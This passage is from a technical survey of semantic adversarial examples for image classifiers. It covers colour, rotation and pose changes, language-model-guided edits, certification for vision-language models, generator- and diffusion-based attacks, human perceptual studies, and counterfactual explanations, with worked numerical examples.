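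Nguyen and colleagues found a connection between two digits tilted in opposite directions by drawing a straight line from one to an adversarial image of an upright digit, and a second line from that image to the other. The network confidently classified all the sampled images on both lines as tilted, although many looked upright. The researchers think the ideal regions for real tasks are also unlikely to be connected, and they recommend at least one layer wider than the input so that a network can keep separate pieces apart.

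## Changing colour, rotation and viewpoint

Most of the paths in the previous section pass through double exposures and other images that no camera would take. Researchers can get paths through ordinary-looking pictures by changing one property of a scene step by step, such as its colours, its rotation or the position of the camera. Each change is controlled by only a few numbers, so a program can test the possible values almost exhaustively, which is impossible in a norm ball.

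### Slices of a decision region

Write T(x, θ) for the image that results from transforming x with the settings θ. For a rotation, θ is one angle. For a rotation followed by a shift, it is an angle and two distances. If f now stands for the label that the classifier returns, the transformation cuts the following slice from the decision region of x:

S = {θ : f(T(x, θ)) = f(x)}

The slice is a set of settings rather than a set of images. For a change of hue, for example, it is one or more arcs of the colour wheel.

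Suppose that T(x, θ) varies continuously with θ, and that a path inside S joins any two settings in S. Applying T along such a path produces a continuous path of images that all have the same label, so all the images in the slice lie in one connected piece of the region. If S is in several pieces, the region may still be connected, because images that T never produces may connect the images from different pieces of S.

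The two-pixel classifier shows how this happens. Let θ run from −0.8 to 0.8, and let the transformation produce the image (0.5 + 0.1θ, 0.7 − θ²). The left pixel is brighter when θ² + 0.1θ − 0.2 is positive, which happens when θ is below −0.5 or above 0.4. The slice for "brighter left" is therefore in two pieces, although the region is a single triangle. A straight line inside the triangle joins the images at the two ends, (0.42, 0.06) and (0.58, 0.06), and only the left pixel changes along it.

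Rotations and shifts change an image continuously if the program interpolates smoothly between pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with weights that vary continuously with the angle or shift. As with the paths between photographs, tests can still miss a narrow gap in the decision region between two tested settings.

### Small to people, large in pixels

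These changes, like the one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues describe, are usually far too large for a norm ball. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plots the size of the change as a handwritten digit moves across its frame. Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ stays close to zero for small shifts, as an ideal measure of similarity would. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) scales, rotates and shifts every test image in CIFAR-10, and none of the resulting images stays within the usual norm limits.

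Edges account for much of the ℓ2 distance between a picture and a shifted copy of it. Suppose a vertical edge runs the full height of a 224-pixel picture, with a brightness difference of 0.5 in all three colours. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 colour values by 0.5 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 13. That is over four times the limit of 3 set in adversarial training for the network that Gaziv and colleagues used to alter what people see.

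Colour shifts can be just as large. Turning a dull red pixel (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) into a dull green one (0.3, 0.6, 0.3) changes its red and green values by 0.3 each, nearly ten times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Raising the limit to 0.3 would not solve the problem, because some CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are closer together than that.

Certificates have the same limitation. Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify large networks, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. The size of the majority determines a radius within which that label cannot change. According to *TSS* (2020), semantic transformations move images too far for these radii to be useful, so its method randomises the settings of the transformation instead. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the inputs of an image generator.

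### Early tests of colour and rotation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the brightest of its three colour numbers). They then shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts:

H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S′ = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

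V′ = V

Their program tried up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts for each image, starting with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did only slightly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

An image counts as a failure if any of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. The first attempt, a single random hue, succeeded for only a little over 14% of images. On average, an image therefore keeps its label over roughly 86% of the colour wheel, but for nearly every image some combined change of hue and saturation changes the label. Hosseini and Poovendran did not ask people to label the results. They relied on psychological evidence that people name objects more by shape than by colour, which is reasonable for ships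 and dogs but would not be for lemons and limes.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tested 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all, and compared the worst result for each image with that of a random rotation and shift:

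| Network | Accuracy on original images | After a random change | After the worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Rotating or shifting a picture can push part of it out of the frame, but this does not explain the failures. Networks trained on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view still had a worst-case accuracy of only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

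Random search found errors more effectively here than following the gradient, which is normally the best method in a norm ball. After 200 gradient steps, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had an accuracy of 62.7%, whereas taking the worst of ten random changes reduced it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck.

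They also found that the angles that cause errors are often not next to each other. This alone does not prove that a slice is broken, since errors at both ends of the range would leave the correct angles in one interval. Where errors and correct answers alternate, the slice for rotation is in pieces. Combinations of rotation and shift might still connect those pieces, as might images that are not rotated or shifted versions of the original.

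Rowe and colleagues tested more of the space around each slice by placing a norm ball around every rotated and shifted image. Their attack first finds the worst of 300 rotations and shifts, then searches the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031 around the result. They compared CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their training:

| Training | Original images | Norm-bounded attack | Rotation and shift | Both in sequence |
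|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Against rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Alternating between these and their combination | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

Training against one kind of change did not protect against the other. A network can give the same label to almost the entire slice even when the decision boundary is very close to every image on it. It can also have wide margins around the photographs but change its label when they are rotated. The combined attack cut accuracy by more than half even for the network trained on all the changes.

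### Maps of an object's poses

Rotating a flat picture can't show an object from a new viewpoint, such as a bus from below, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used three-dimensional models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, and turned them into pictures with a program called a renderer. Their θ has six numbers, three for the object's rotation and three for its position. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly named 83% of the pictures rendered in views typical of ImageNet, but for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of random poses.

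In the 3.09% figure, upside-down buses and tiny, distant objects count as much as everyday views. Correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so many failures may involve objects that were too small. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but they also consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

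A second experiment measured how far the slice extends around a correctly classified pose. For each object, the team took 100 such poses and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values. The median smallest change that produced an error was 8.0 degrees for pitch (tilting forwards or backwards), 9.2 degrees for roll, 10.3 degrees for yaw (turning left or right) and two pixels for a sideways shift, so many poses failed after smaller changes. However, the starting poses were chosen at random from the few that the network got right, and some were probably already close to the edge of the slice. The results therefore do not show how far a bus can turn from a standard front view before the label changes.

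AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is less striking because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on new poses of the same objects to 6.7%, but the rate was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. It had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, but little about how rotation changes the appearance of other objects in their classes.

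The one-way rule applies only approximately to these pictures. The team's main renderer sets each pixel's colour in a discrete step, so a pixel can change abruptly when the edge of the object passes over it. A renderer that blended colours at the edges would largely restore continuity.

When only two settings vary, researchers can map the whole slice. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on views of 100 shapes from ten classes, such as chairs and cups. They varied the camera's azimuth (the direction from which it looks) through a full circle and its elevation from −10 to 90 degrees, and recorded each network's confidence in the correct class at about 4,000 views per shape.

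The maps contain what Hamdi and Ghanem call semantic traps, patches of views where confidence collapses, surrounded by views where it is high. They were most obvious for Inception-v3 and for complicated shapes. A trap leaves a hole in the slice but does not split it, because a path can go around the trap. The decision region itself may not have a hole, because a loop of views around the trap might still shrink to a point through images that are not views of the object, the way Swaminathan and Akgün filled their loops.

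Several networks had some weak spots at the same angles, which suggests that those views are rare in the training photographs. To compare the networks, Hamdi and Ghanem started from four views and expanded a rectangle of camera angles around each while confidence stayed high. The average rectangle covered 16.8% of the map for ResNet-50, 9.7% for VGG-11, 8.9% for AlexNet and 7.9% for Inception-v3, although Inception-v3 made the fewest errors on ImageNet.

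This ranking has two weaknesses. A rectangle fits a curved or diagonal area badly, and the team averaged differing results from three ways of growing it. They also kept a shape only if ResNet's average confidence in it reached 0.1, which may have favoured ResNet-50.

### Edits described in words

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which settings to vary. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, published in September 2026, let a language model choose the changes. Their method sees only the classifier's confidences, not its weights or gradients, and may query it at most 100 times per photograph:

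1. A language model that can also read images looks at the photograph and suggests three edits: a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour.
2. An image editor carries out each instruction.
3. The classifier rates each result. The score is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the correct one, so a positive score means a wrong label.
4. The program combines edits if this raises the score, and the language model proposes variations on the best one.

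The search ends when the classifier mislabels the image and the language model judges the main object unchanged and the picture plausible. Across eight ImageNet classifiers, the search succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, and successful searches needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, but they were also older designs than most of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their training.

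People did not check the edited pictures. The editor redraws the entire image and may alter the object in ways that the language model does not detect, so some successes may not be genuine sensitivity failures. The method also produces no slice, because a sentence has no setting that a program can increase smoothly from zero. Each success identifies one image outside the region but gives no information about what lies between that image and the photograph.

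More surprisingly, the instructions can be reused. Song and colleagues applied those that had worked against Swin, a vision transformer, unchanged to 50 new photographs of each class. Swin mislabelled 36.7% of them and ResNet-50 mislabelled 49.5%. These percentages appear to include photographs that the networks would have mislabelled without any edit. By Hamdi and Ghanem's figures, an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet.

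A better comparison is with instructions from a simpler search, which had no set categories of edit and did not learn from earlier attempts. Those instructions led to error rates of 27.5% for Swin and 33.4% for ResNet-50. The gap is partly because the calculation counts a class as zero if the search found no successful instruction for it. Even so, the results suggest that some edits move many photographs of a class out of its region, and that different networks share these weaknesses.

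### Certifying a path between two descriptions

Testing individual pictures cannot prove that the label stays the same between them. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly where a vision-language model's label changes along a continuous path, but the path does not consist of images.

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Each converts its input into an embedding, a vector scaled to unit length. To classify a picture with embedding z, the model compares it with the embedding u_c of a caption for each class c, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and chooses the class with the largest dot product z·u_c. The boundary between classes c and k lies where z·(u_c − u_k) = 0, so it is flat except for the curvature of the sphere on which all embeddings lie.

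To represent a change of shape, the user writes two captions that differ only in the relevant word, for example by adding "triangular" before "gyoza". The embeddings of the two captions span a plane. The method splits z into a part of length r inside this plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part and leaves the second alone:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥

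Here e₁ is the embedding of the first caption, and e₂ is the direction in the plane perpendicular to it. The path starts at the picture's own angle and typically ends at the angle of the second caption. The margin of class c over class k is the dot product of γ(φ) with u_c − u_k:

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

A = r e₁·(u_c − u_k), B = r e₂·(u_c − u_k), C = z⊥·(u_c − u_k)

The label can change only where a margin is zero. Suppose that A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, and that the picture's own angle is 0. The margin starts at 0.4. Since √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, the formula is the same as:

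m(φ) = 0.5 cos(φ + 53.1°) + 0.1

This is zero when the cosine is −0.2, which first happens at φ + 53.1° = 101.5°, or φ ≈ 48.4°. If the second caption lies at 60°, the certificate covers the first 81% of the path. With more than two classes, the program solves the same equation for every pair of classes and sorts the crossings, which divides the path into intervals with one label each.

#### What the certificate covers

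The calculation is exact for the path γ, but the embedding of a real picture of a triangular gyoza may lie off that path. Yang and colleagues allow for this with an error budget δ. If the true embedding is within δ of the path, the label is still certain wherever the margin over every rival class k is greater than δ‖u_c − u_k‖₂. In the example, suppose the distance between the caption embeddings is 1 and δ is 0.1. The margin then exceeds the required 0.1 only up to 36.9°, so the label could actually change anywhere between 36.9° and 60.4°.

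Yang and colleagues did not estimate how large the error is for real pictures, so the user has to choose δ. Because γ(φ) has length 1, no margin can exceed ‖u_c − u_k‖₂, so the method cannot certify anything with a budget of 1 or more. The team acknowledges that the bound becomes very conservative when the embeddings of pictures and captions are far apart.

Even with δ = 0, the certificate describes a slice through a region of embedding space, not image space. Flat boundaries already guarantee that each class's region on the sphere of embeddings is in one piece. The set of all pictures that the image network maps into that region could still be in many pieces in image space. Some points on the path may not be the embedding of any picture.

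This also makes it hard to say whether a change of label is an error. For one photograph of gyoza, the certificate gives the label "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular" and "samosa" after that. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so the change could be an error, but there is no picture at the crossing point for people to label.

To test how well such paths match visible changes, the team collected sequences of pictures in which the property gradually changes and fitted an arc through their embeddings. They then compared the share of the arc that keeps the original label with the share of the picture sequence that does. For AI-generated colour changes in photographs of pets, the two shares differed by 6.9 percentage points on average. A certificate for the straight line between the first and last pictures was off by 12.6 points.

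Agreement was perfect in several other tests, but the team warns that this can happen simply because the label never changes along the fitted arc, in which case it is weak evidence that the method locates boundaries correctly. For real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the average difference was 26.8 points. Those photographs differ in more than viewpoint, and CLIP itself put them in order, so the sequences may explain part of the mismatch.

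## Adversarial images from generative models, checked by people

The edits that Song, Go and Jung collected all start from a photograph. A researcher can also search for an entirely new picture that the classifier mislabels. People then have to judge what each picture shows.

### Searching a generator's inputs

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network whose generator g takes a list z of random numbers and a class y. The image g(z, y) is usually a recognisable picture of class y, because training rewards the generator when a helper classifier c assigns the image to y.

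To attack a classifier f, the team chooses the class that people should see, y_s, and the wrong label that f should give, y_t. The program draws a random list z⁰ and then adjusts z to minimise the following loss, where f(y | x) and c(y | x) are confidences:

−log f(y_t | g(z, y_s)) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y_s | g(z, y_s))

The first term pulls the picture towards the wrong label. The second penalises moving any number in z by more than ε, because otherwise the search might return the same picture every time. The third keeps the helper classifier confident that the picture shows y_s. However, the helper can also be wrong, and *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that even a picture the helper classifies as y_s may not look realistic to people.

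Song's team therefore showed each picture to five online workers, who could also answer that it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

The first targets were two MNIST networks with certificates that attacks with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 succeed at most 35.0% of the time on one network and 5.8% on the other. The generator search produced 1,000 misclassified pictures per digit for each network. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the pictures for the first network and 88.8% for the second. The certificates are still correct, because they cover only balls around particular MNIST digits, and a generated digit can lie outside all of them.

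The team also attacked adversarially trained networks for MNIST, for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and for sorting the celebrity faces in CelebA by gender:

| Adversarially trained network | Norm-bounded attack | Generator search | Generator search with added pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from Mądry and colleagues | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

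The norm-bounded attack had the easier goal, since any wrong label counted, while the generator search had to reach a particular one.

### What the success rate counts

In the tests on certified networks, every picture was misclassified by design, and the success rate is the share that people still assigned to the intended class. It was 96.3% for the digit 8 but only 57.3% for the digit 1 on the better-certified network, which means that many of the generated 1s no longer looked like a 1. None of these percentages is the classifier's error rate, so the lower figure is not evidence that the network handles real 1s better than real 8s.

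Suppose again that the two-pixel classifier assigns the label "brighter right" to every image whose left pixel is above 0.9. A generator for "brighter left" produces the images (t, 0.2), with t between 0.2 and 1. A search that keeps raising t finds an error from every starting point, so its success rate is 100%. But the classifier mislabels only 12.5% of the generator's images, and 19% of all images that are brighter on the left. If the generator could only reach t = 0.8, the search's success rate would be zero, even though the classifier would make the same errors.

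Most of the mistakes were also specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues tested five other networks on the digits that people had approved and that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues. An ordinary network of the same design labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and the least accurate of the five labelled 77.1% correctly.

### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so a classifier can influence each one. Researchers first used this technique, called classifier guidance, to make a diffusion model draw a chosen class. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes an image more typical of a class is the sum of two gradients. The diffusion model supplies one, which makes the image more typical of images in general, and the other raises the classifier's confidence in the class.

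An attacker asks the diffusion model for one class and takes the classifier's gradient for another. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, first let the diffusion model remove some noise in the usual way, which gives an image x̄, and then apply this correction:

x̃ = x̄ + σ² s ∇ log p_f(y_t | x̄)

Here p_f is the target classifier's confidence, σ² is the amount of random noise in the current step, and s sets the strength of the guidance. In the two-pixel example, suppose x̄ is (0.6, 0.4) and y_t is "brighter right", for which the unaltered classifier's confidence is 0.31. The gradient is about (−2.76, 2.76). If σ²s is 0.02, the image moves to (0.545, 0.455) and the confidence rises to 0.41. The diffusion model continues from this image, still generating the class that the attacker requested. After a complete run, the method also adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process.

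The classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a half-finished, noisy picture may be misleading. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the classifier to an estimate of the finished picture, blended with the original photograph.

Huang and Tang report a success rate of 97.6% on a ResNet-50, but their formal definition of an adversarial image requires only that the attacker asked for class y and the classifier predicted the target class y_t, regardless of what people see. If the guidance is strong enough to make the image show the target class, the classifier is right and the attack is wrongly counted as a success. This is more likely with adversarially trained networks, because their gradients can change what people see, as Gaziv and colleagues found.

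### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and the classifier gets wrong. Their definition uses no reference image. Hosseini and Poovendran start from a photograph and allow any change of hue and saturation, such as turning a dog bright green, assuming that people will still name the same object. Other researchers also start from a photograph but want a large pixel change that people do not notice. Jiang's team, for example, requires the result to be "naturally similar" to the original.

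All of these methods drop the limit on pixel distance, and many limit something else instead. Jiang and colleagues keep the diffusion model's starting noise within a small norm ball, and Song's second term constrains z in a similar way. These searches are still local, but a small change to the generator's inputs can change every pixel substantially.

#### A contest with no reference image

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. The defending classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It had to be right on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures and could abstain on anything else. Attackers received its code and weights. A single picture broke the defence if every human judge agreed that it was an unambiguous bird or bicycle and the classifier gave the other answer. The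 first defence to survive for 90 days would receive half the prize money.

If a classifier abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold, the pictures it labels "bird" form a superlevel set of its confidence in that label. The contest tests whether this set contains even one obvious bicycle, not whether it contains all the birds, so a defender could win with a classifier that abstains very often.

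The organisers' warm-up tested defences against fixed attacks, using 1,000 ℓ∞ examples, 100 ℓ2 examples and 1,000 rotated or shifted pictures. The contest page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every test, with abstention allowed on 20% of the pictures. Brown and colleagues had warned that a defence could be tailored to these attacks without resisting others, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the defence would handle arbitrary pictures.

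The full contest apparently never opened. The organisers' last status note dates from April 2020, when they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms. In December 2025, the software index Good First Issue still listed the project's last change as 17 September 2020.

### Do people notice the changes?

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether published attacks are as hard to notice as their inventors had suggested. They start from a photograph x that the classifier labels correctly, and set three conditions for a changed image x′:

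- People most often give x′ the same label as x.
- The classifier gives x′ a different label.
- People find images like x′ about as authentic as real photographs: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

R is a person's rating, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and E is the average. The team set Δ to 0.2, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of participants. The definition is meant to exclude pictures made from scratch, like those of Song and colleagues, because they have no original to compare with.

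The study covered six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. SemanticAdv (the method of Hosseini and Poovendran), cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. The 346 participants had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack.

| Attack | Success against the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real photographs | Gap |
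|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six passed. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the permitted 0.2, and AdvPP rarely fooled the network. Its images also made people more suspicious of the real photographs, which received their lowest average rating in that experiment.

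The participants knew that some pictures had been altered and were looking for signs of it, so someone glancing at a picture for another reason might miss the same changes. The choice of network also matters, because an adversarially trained one probably forces attackers to make larger changes, as Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also concern authenticity, not content. People can see that someone has recoloured a lizard and still call it a lizard, and the image is then still a sensitivity failure in the looser sense of "unrestricted".

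Automatic checks were a poor substitute for human judgment. A combined ranking from eight standard measures of image quality put Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious. GPT-4o, from 2024, recognised 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better, but a search that relies on a language model to approve its results, like Song, Go and Jung's, still needs to be compared with human judgment in the same way.

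### Sampling a whole concept

Staying close to one photograph makes an attacker's task harder. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, instead try to preserve a concept, such as one particular corgi, while its pose, surroundings and the camera's viewpoint may all change. They represent the concept C by a probability distribution over pictures of it and draw samples from a product:

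p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x | y_t) · p_dis(x | C)

The factor p_vic is large where the classifier favours the wrong label y_t, and p_dis is large where x looks like a picture of the corgi. If p_dis is concentrated around one photograph, the two factors may hardly overlap. The classifier then tends to label a sample correctly, or the sample tends to no longer look like the corgi. With a wider p_dis, both factors are reasonably large in more places.

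The team used 26 animals, toys and everyday objects, with five or six photographs of each. To add variety, they adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to each object and produced 30 more pictures of it. They then trained a diffusion model on the enlarged set to serve as p_dis. With 30 target labels per object, each method had 780 attempts at fooling an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Method | Reached the target label | Similarity score in a user study |
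|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 1.2% | 0.19 |
| ACA | 6.0% | 0.28 |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 0.76 |
| Same sampling method, one photograph | 59.2% | 0.80 |
| Whole concept, cautious selection | 97.8% | 0.97 |
| Whole concept, aggressive selection | 97.8% | 0.88 |

The two selection rules differ only when the classifier ranks the target label equally high for several samples. The cautious rule then keeps the sample with the lowest confidence in the target, and the aggressive rule keeps the one with the highest. The lower similarity score under the aggressive rule is consistent with the concern that guidance can put too much of the target class into the image.

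Fazlija and colleagues tested the single-photograph version as AdvPP. Its images could score 0.80 for similarity in one study and, in another, fail a test of whether the changes went unnoticed, although the two studies attacked different networks.

Both sampling methods count the best of ten attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally difficult, a success rate of 97.8% would require only 32% of individual samples to succeed, and 59.2% would require about 9%. Even the 32% would not be the share of corgi pictures that the network mislabels, because p_vic biases the sampling towards errors.

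The images seldom fooled other networks. With aggressive selection, the target label appeared among another network's top five predictions at most 11.5% of the time. This agrees with the MNIST results of Song and colleagues and suggests that sampling a whole concept mostly finds weaknesses specific to one network.

### Changes inside the generator

Early layers of a generator affect the layout and the shape of objects in the picture, and later ones affect texture and fine detail. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, used this to compare how classifiers respond to coarse and fine changes. They generated a picture with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and added a small number to each activation, scaled by how much that activation normally varies. They used a gradient search to find additions that led to a randomly chosen wrong label, and gradually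 relaxed a limit on the additions' total ℓ2 size until the search succeeded.

One person, who did not know the purpose of the study, labelled the pictures before and after the change. The team dropped any picture that no longer showed the original class. The average size of the remaining changes was:

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
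| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained in ℓ2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude in their summary that adversarial training against pixel changes is "counterproductive" for robustness to semantic ones, but their results support this only for the first six layers. There, fooling the adversarially trained networks took changes about a third as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 did. In the last six layers, it took changes about 14 to 19 times as large, and when the search could use all layers, more than eight times as large.

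They explain the weakness by saying that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, so it relies more on shape and layout, including unreliable cues such as the usual background. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

Later figures allow a rough check. Huang and Tang list success rates for three of the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, which can be set beside the results of Fazlija and colleagues on an adversarially trained one:

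| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 92.5% | 30.8% |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 91.4% | 92.2% |

The two studies used different photographs, and Fazlija's team chose ones that the network classified correctly with its highest confidence, which are harder to attack. Even so, adversarial training does not appear to have made any of these attacks much easier. The transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues had mixed results. With aggressive selection, 50 of the 780 concept images fooled an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B7, compared with 31 for the ordinary version. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 did slightly better than its ordinary version, with 29 images fooling it compared with 37.

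None of these later tests isolates changes to an object's shape or a scene's layout, so they neither confirm nor refute the finding for the first six layers. They do count against the broader claim that adversarial training generally makes semantic changes more dangerous. The effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of change. For rotations, Rowe and colleagues found that a network trained against ℓ∞ changes did worse than an ordinary one.

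### Where the generator cannot go

A search over a generator doesn't have to stay near a photograph, so it can find errors far from every test image, but only among pictures the generator can make. The version of BigGAN that Pope and colleagues used has 128 inputs, so its pictures of a fixed class form a set of at most 128 dimensions. That set has no volume in the space of all images, so counting the errors in it cannot measure what share of a decision region is wrong.

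The sheet also leaves out most of the small perturbations that norm-bounded searches find, because these mostly lead away from realistic images, as experiments by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi suggested. Song and colleagues partly fill this gap by also letting the search add a little noise to each pixel. This raised the success rate on SVHN by 7.4 percentage points but lowered it on CelebA by 4.4.

Some realistic pictures are missing too. A generator learns from a collection of images and may rarely or never produce the unusual ones, which could be where a classifier is weakest. The problem is acute for the corgi's distribution, because Stable Diffusion XL generated about five-sixths of the pictures that define it. If that model never generates a picture of the dog from below, the attack is unlikely to test that view.

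Sampling from a generator without searching for errors gives a meaningful error rate, but only for the images that generator produces. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained a generator on MNIST digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They identified the generator's internal settings that most affected a classifier's confidence, then measured the classifier's accuracy on generated digits at increasing distances from the typical correctly classified one. Accuracy fell with distance, and it fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits. They excluded the most distant samples because these were few and poorly generated. The accuracy curves therefore end where the generator becomes unreliable, which may be far from the edge of the classifier's decision region.

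## Smallest realistic edits that change the predicted class

Researchers make counterfactual images to find out what must change in a photograph for the classifier to choose another class. For example, a horse needs stripes before the classifier should relabel it "zebra". The attacks in the previous section succeed when the classifier names a class other than the one shown, but people should agree with the new label of a counterfactual image. A successful edit therefore changes the oracle label and the model's label together, and counts as neither a sensitivity failure nor an invariance failure.

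### Three requirements

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, require that the edited image x′ gets the target label y′ with high confidence, looks like a natural image, and differs from the original x by the smallest meaningful change. A single objective can combine these requirements:

minimise over x′: a · L(x′, y′) + b · d(x′, x) − c · log q(x′ | y′)

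L is the classifier's loss for the target class, d is a distance, and q measures how probable x′ is among real images of the target class. The weights a, b and c balance the terms. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the first and third terms as constraints, so the goal is to find the closest image that has the label y′ and q above some threshold.

If c is zero, this is essentially the problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved in 2013, and for a standard classifier the solution is an ordinary adversarial example. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that even the one-step gradient method can often reach the target label while staying close to the original, but that it doesn't make a realistic change that people would recognise as meaningful.

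In the two-pixel example, the smallest edit to (0.6, 0.4) that changes the predicted class ends just past (0.5, 0.5), about 0.14 away. If the right pixel in real "brighter right" images is always brighter by at least 0.4, the closest realistic image of that class is (0.3, 0.7), about 0.42 from the original image.

The realism term has to refer to the target class. A ladybird with invisible noise added is still a realistic picture of a ladybird, so a generator that has learned only what photographs look like in general does not penalize it. When Augustin and colleagues guided such a diffusion model with a standard Swin transformer, the transformer labelled the result "weevil" with 99% confidence, although the ladybird had hardly changed.

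Nobody can calculate q exactly for photographs, so each method needs a substitute.

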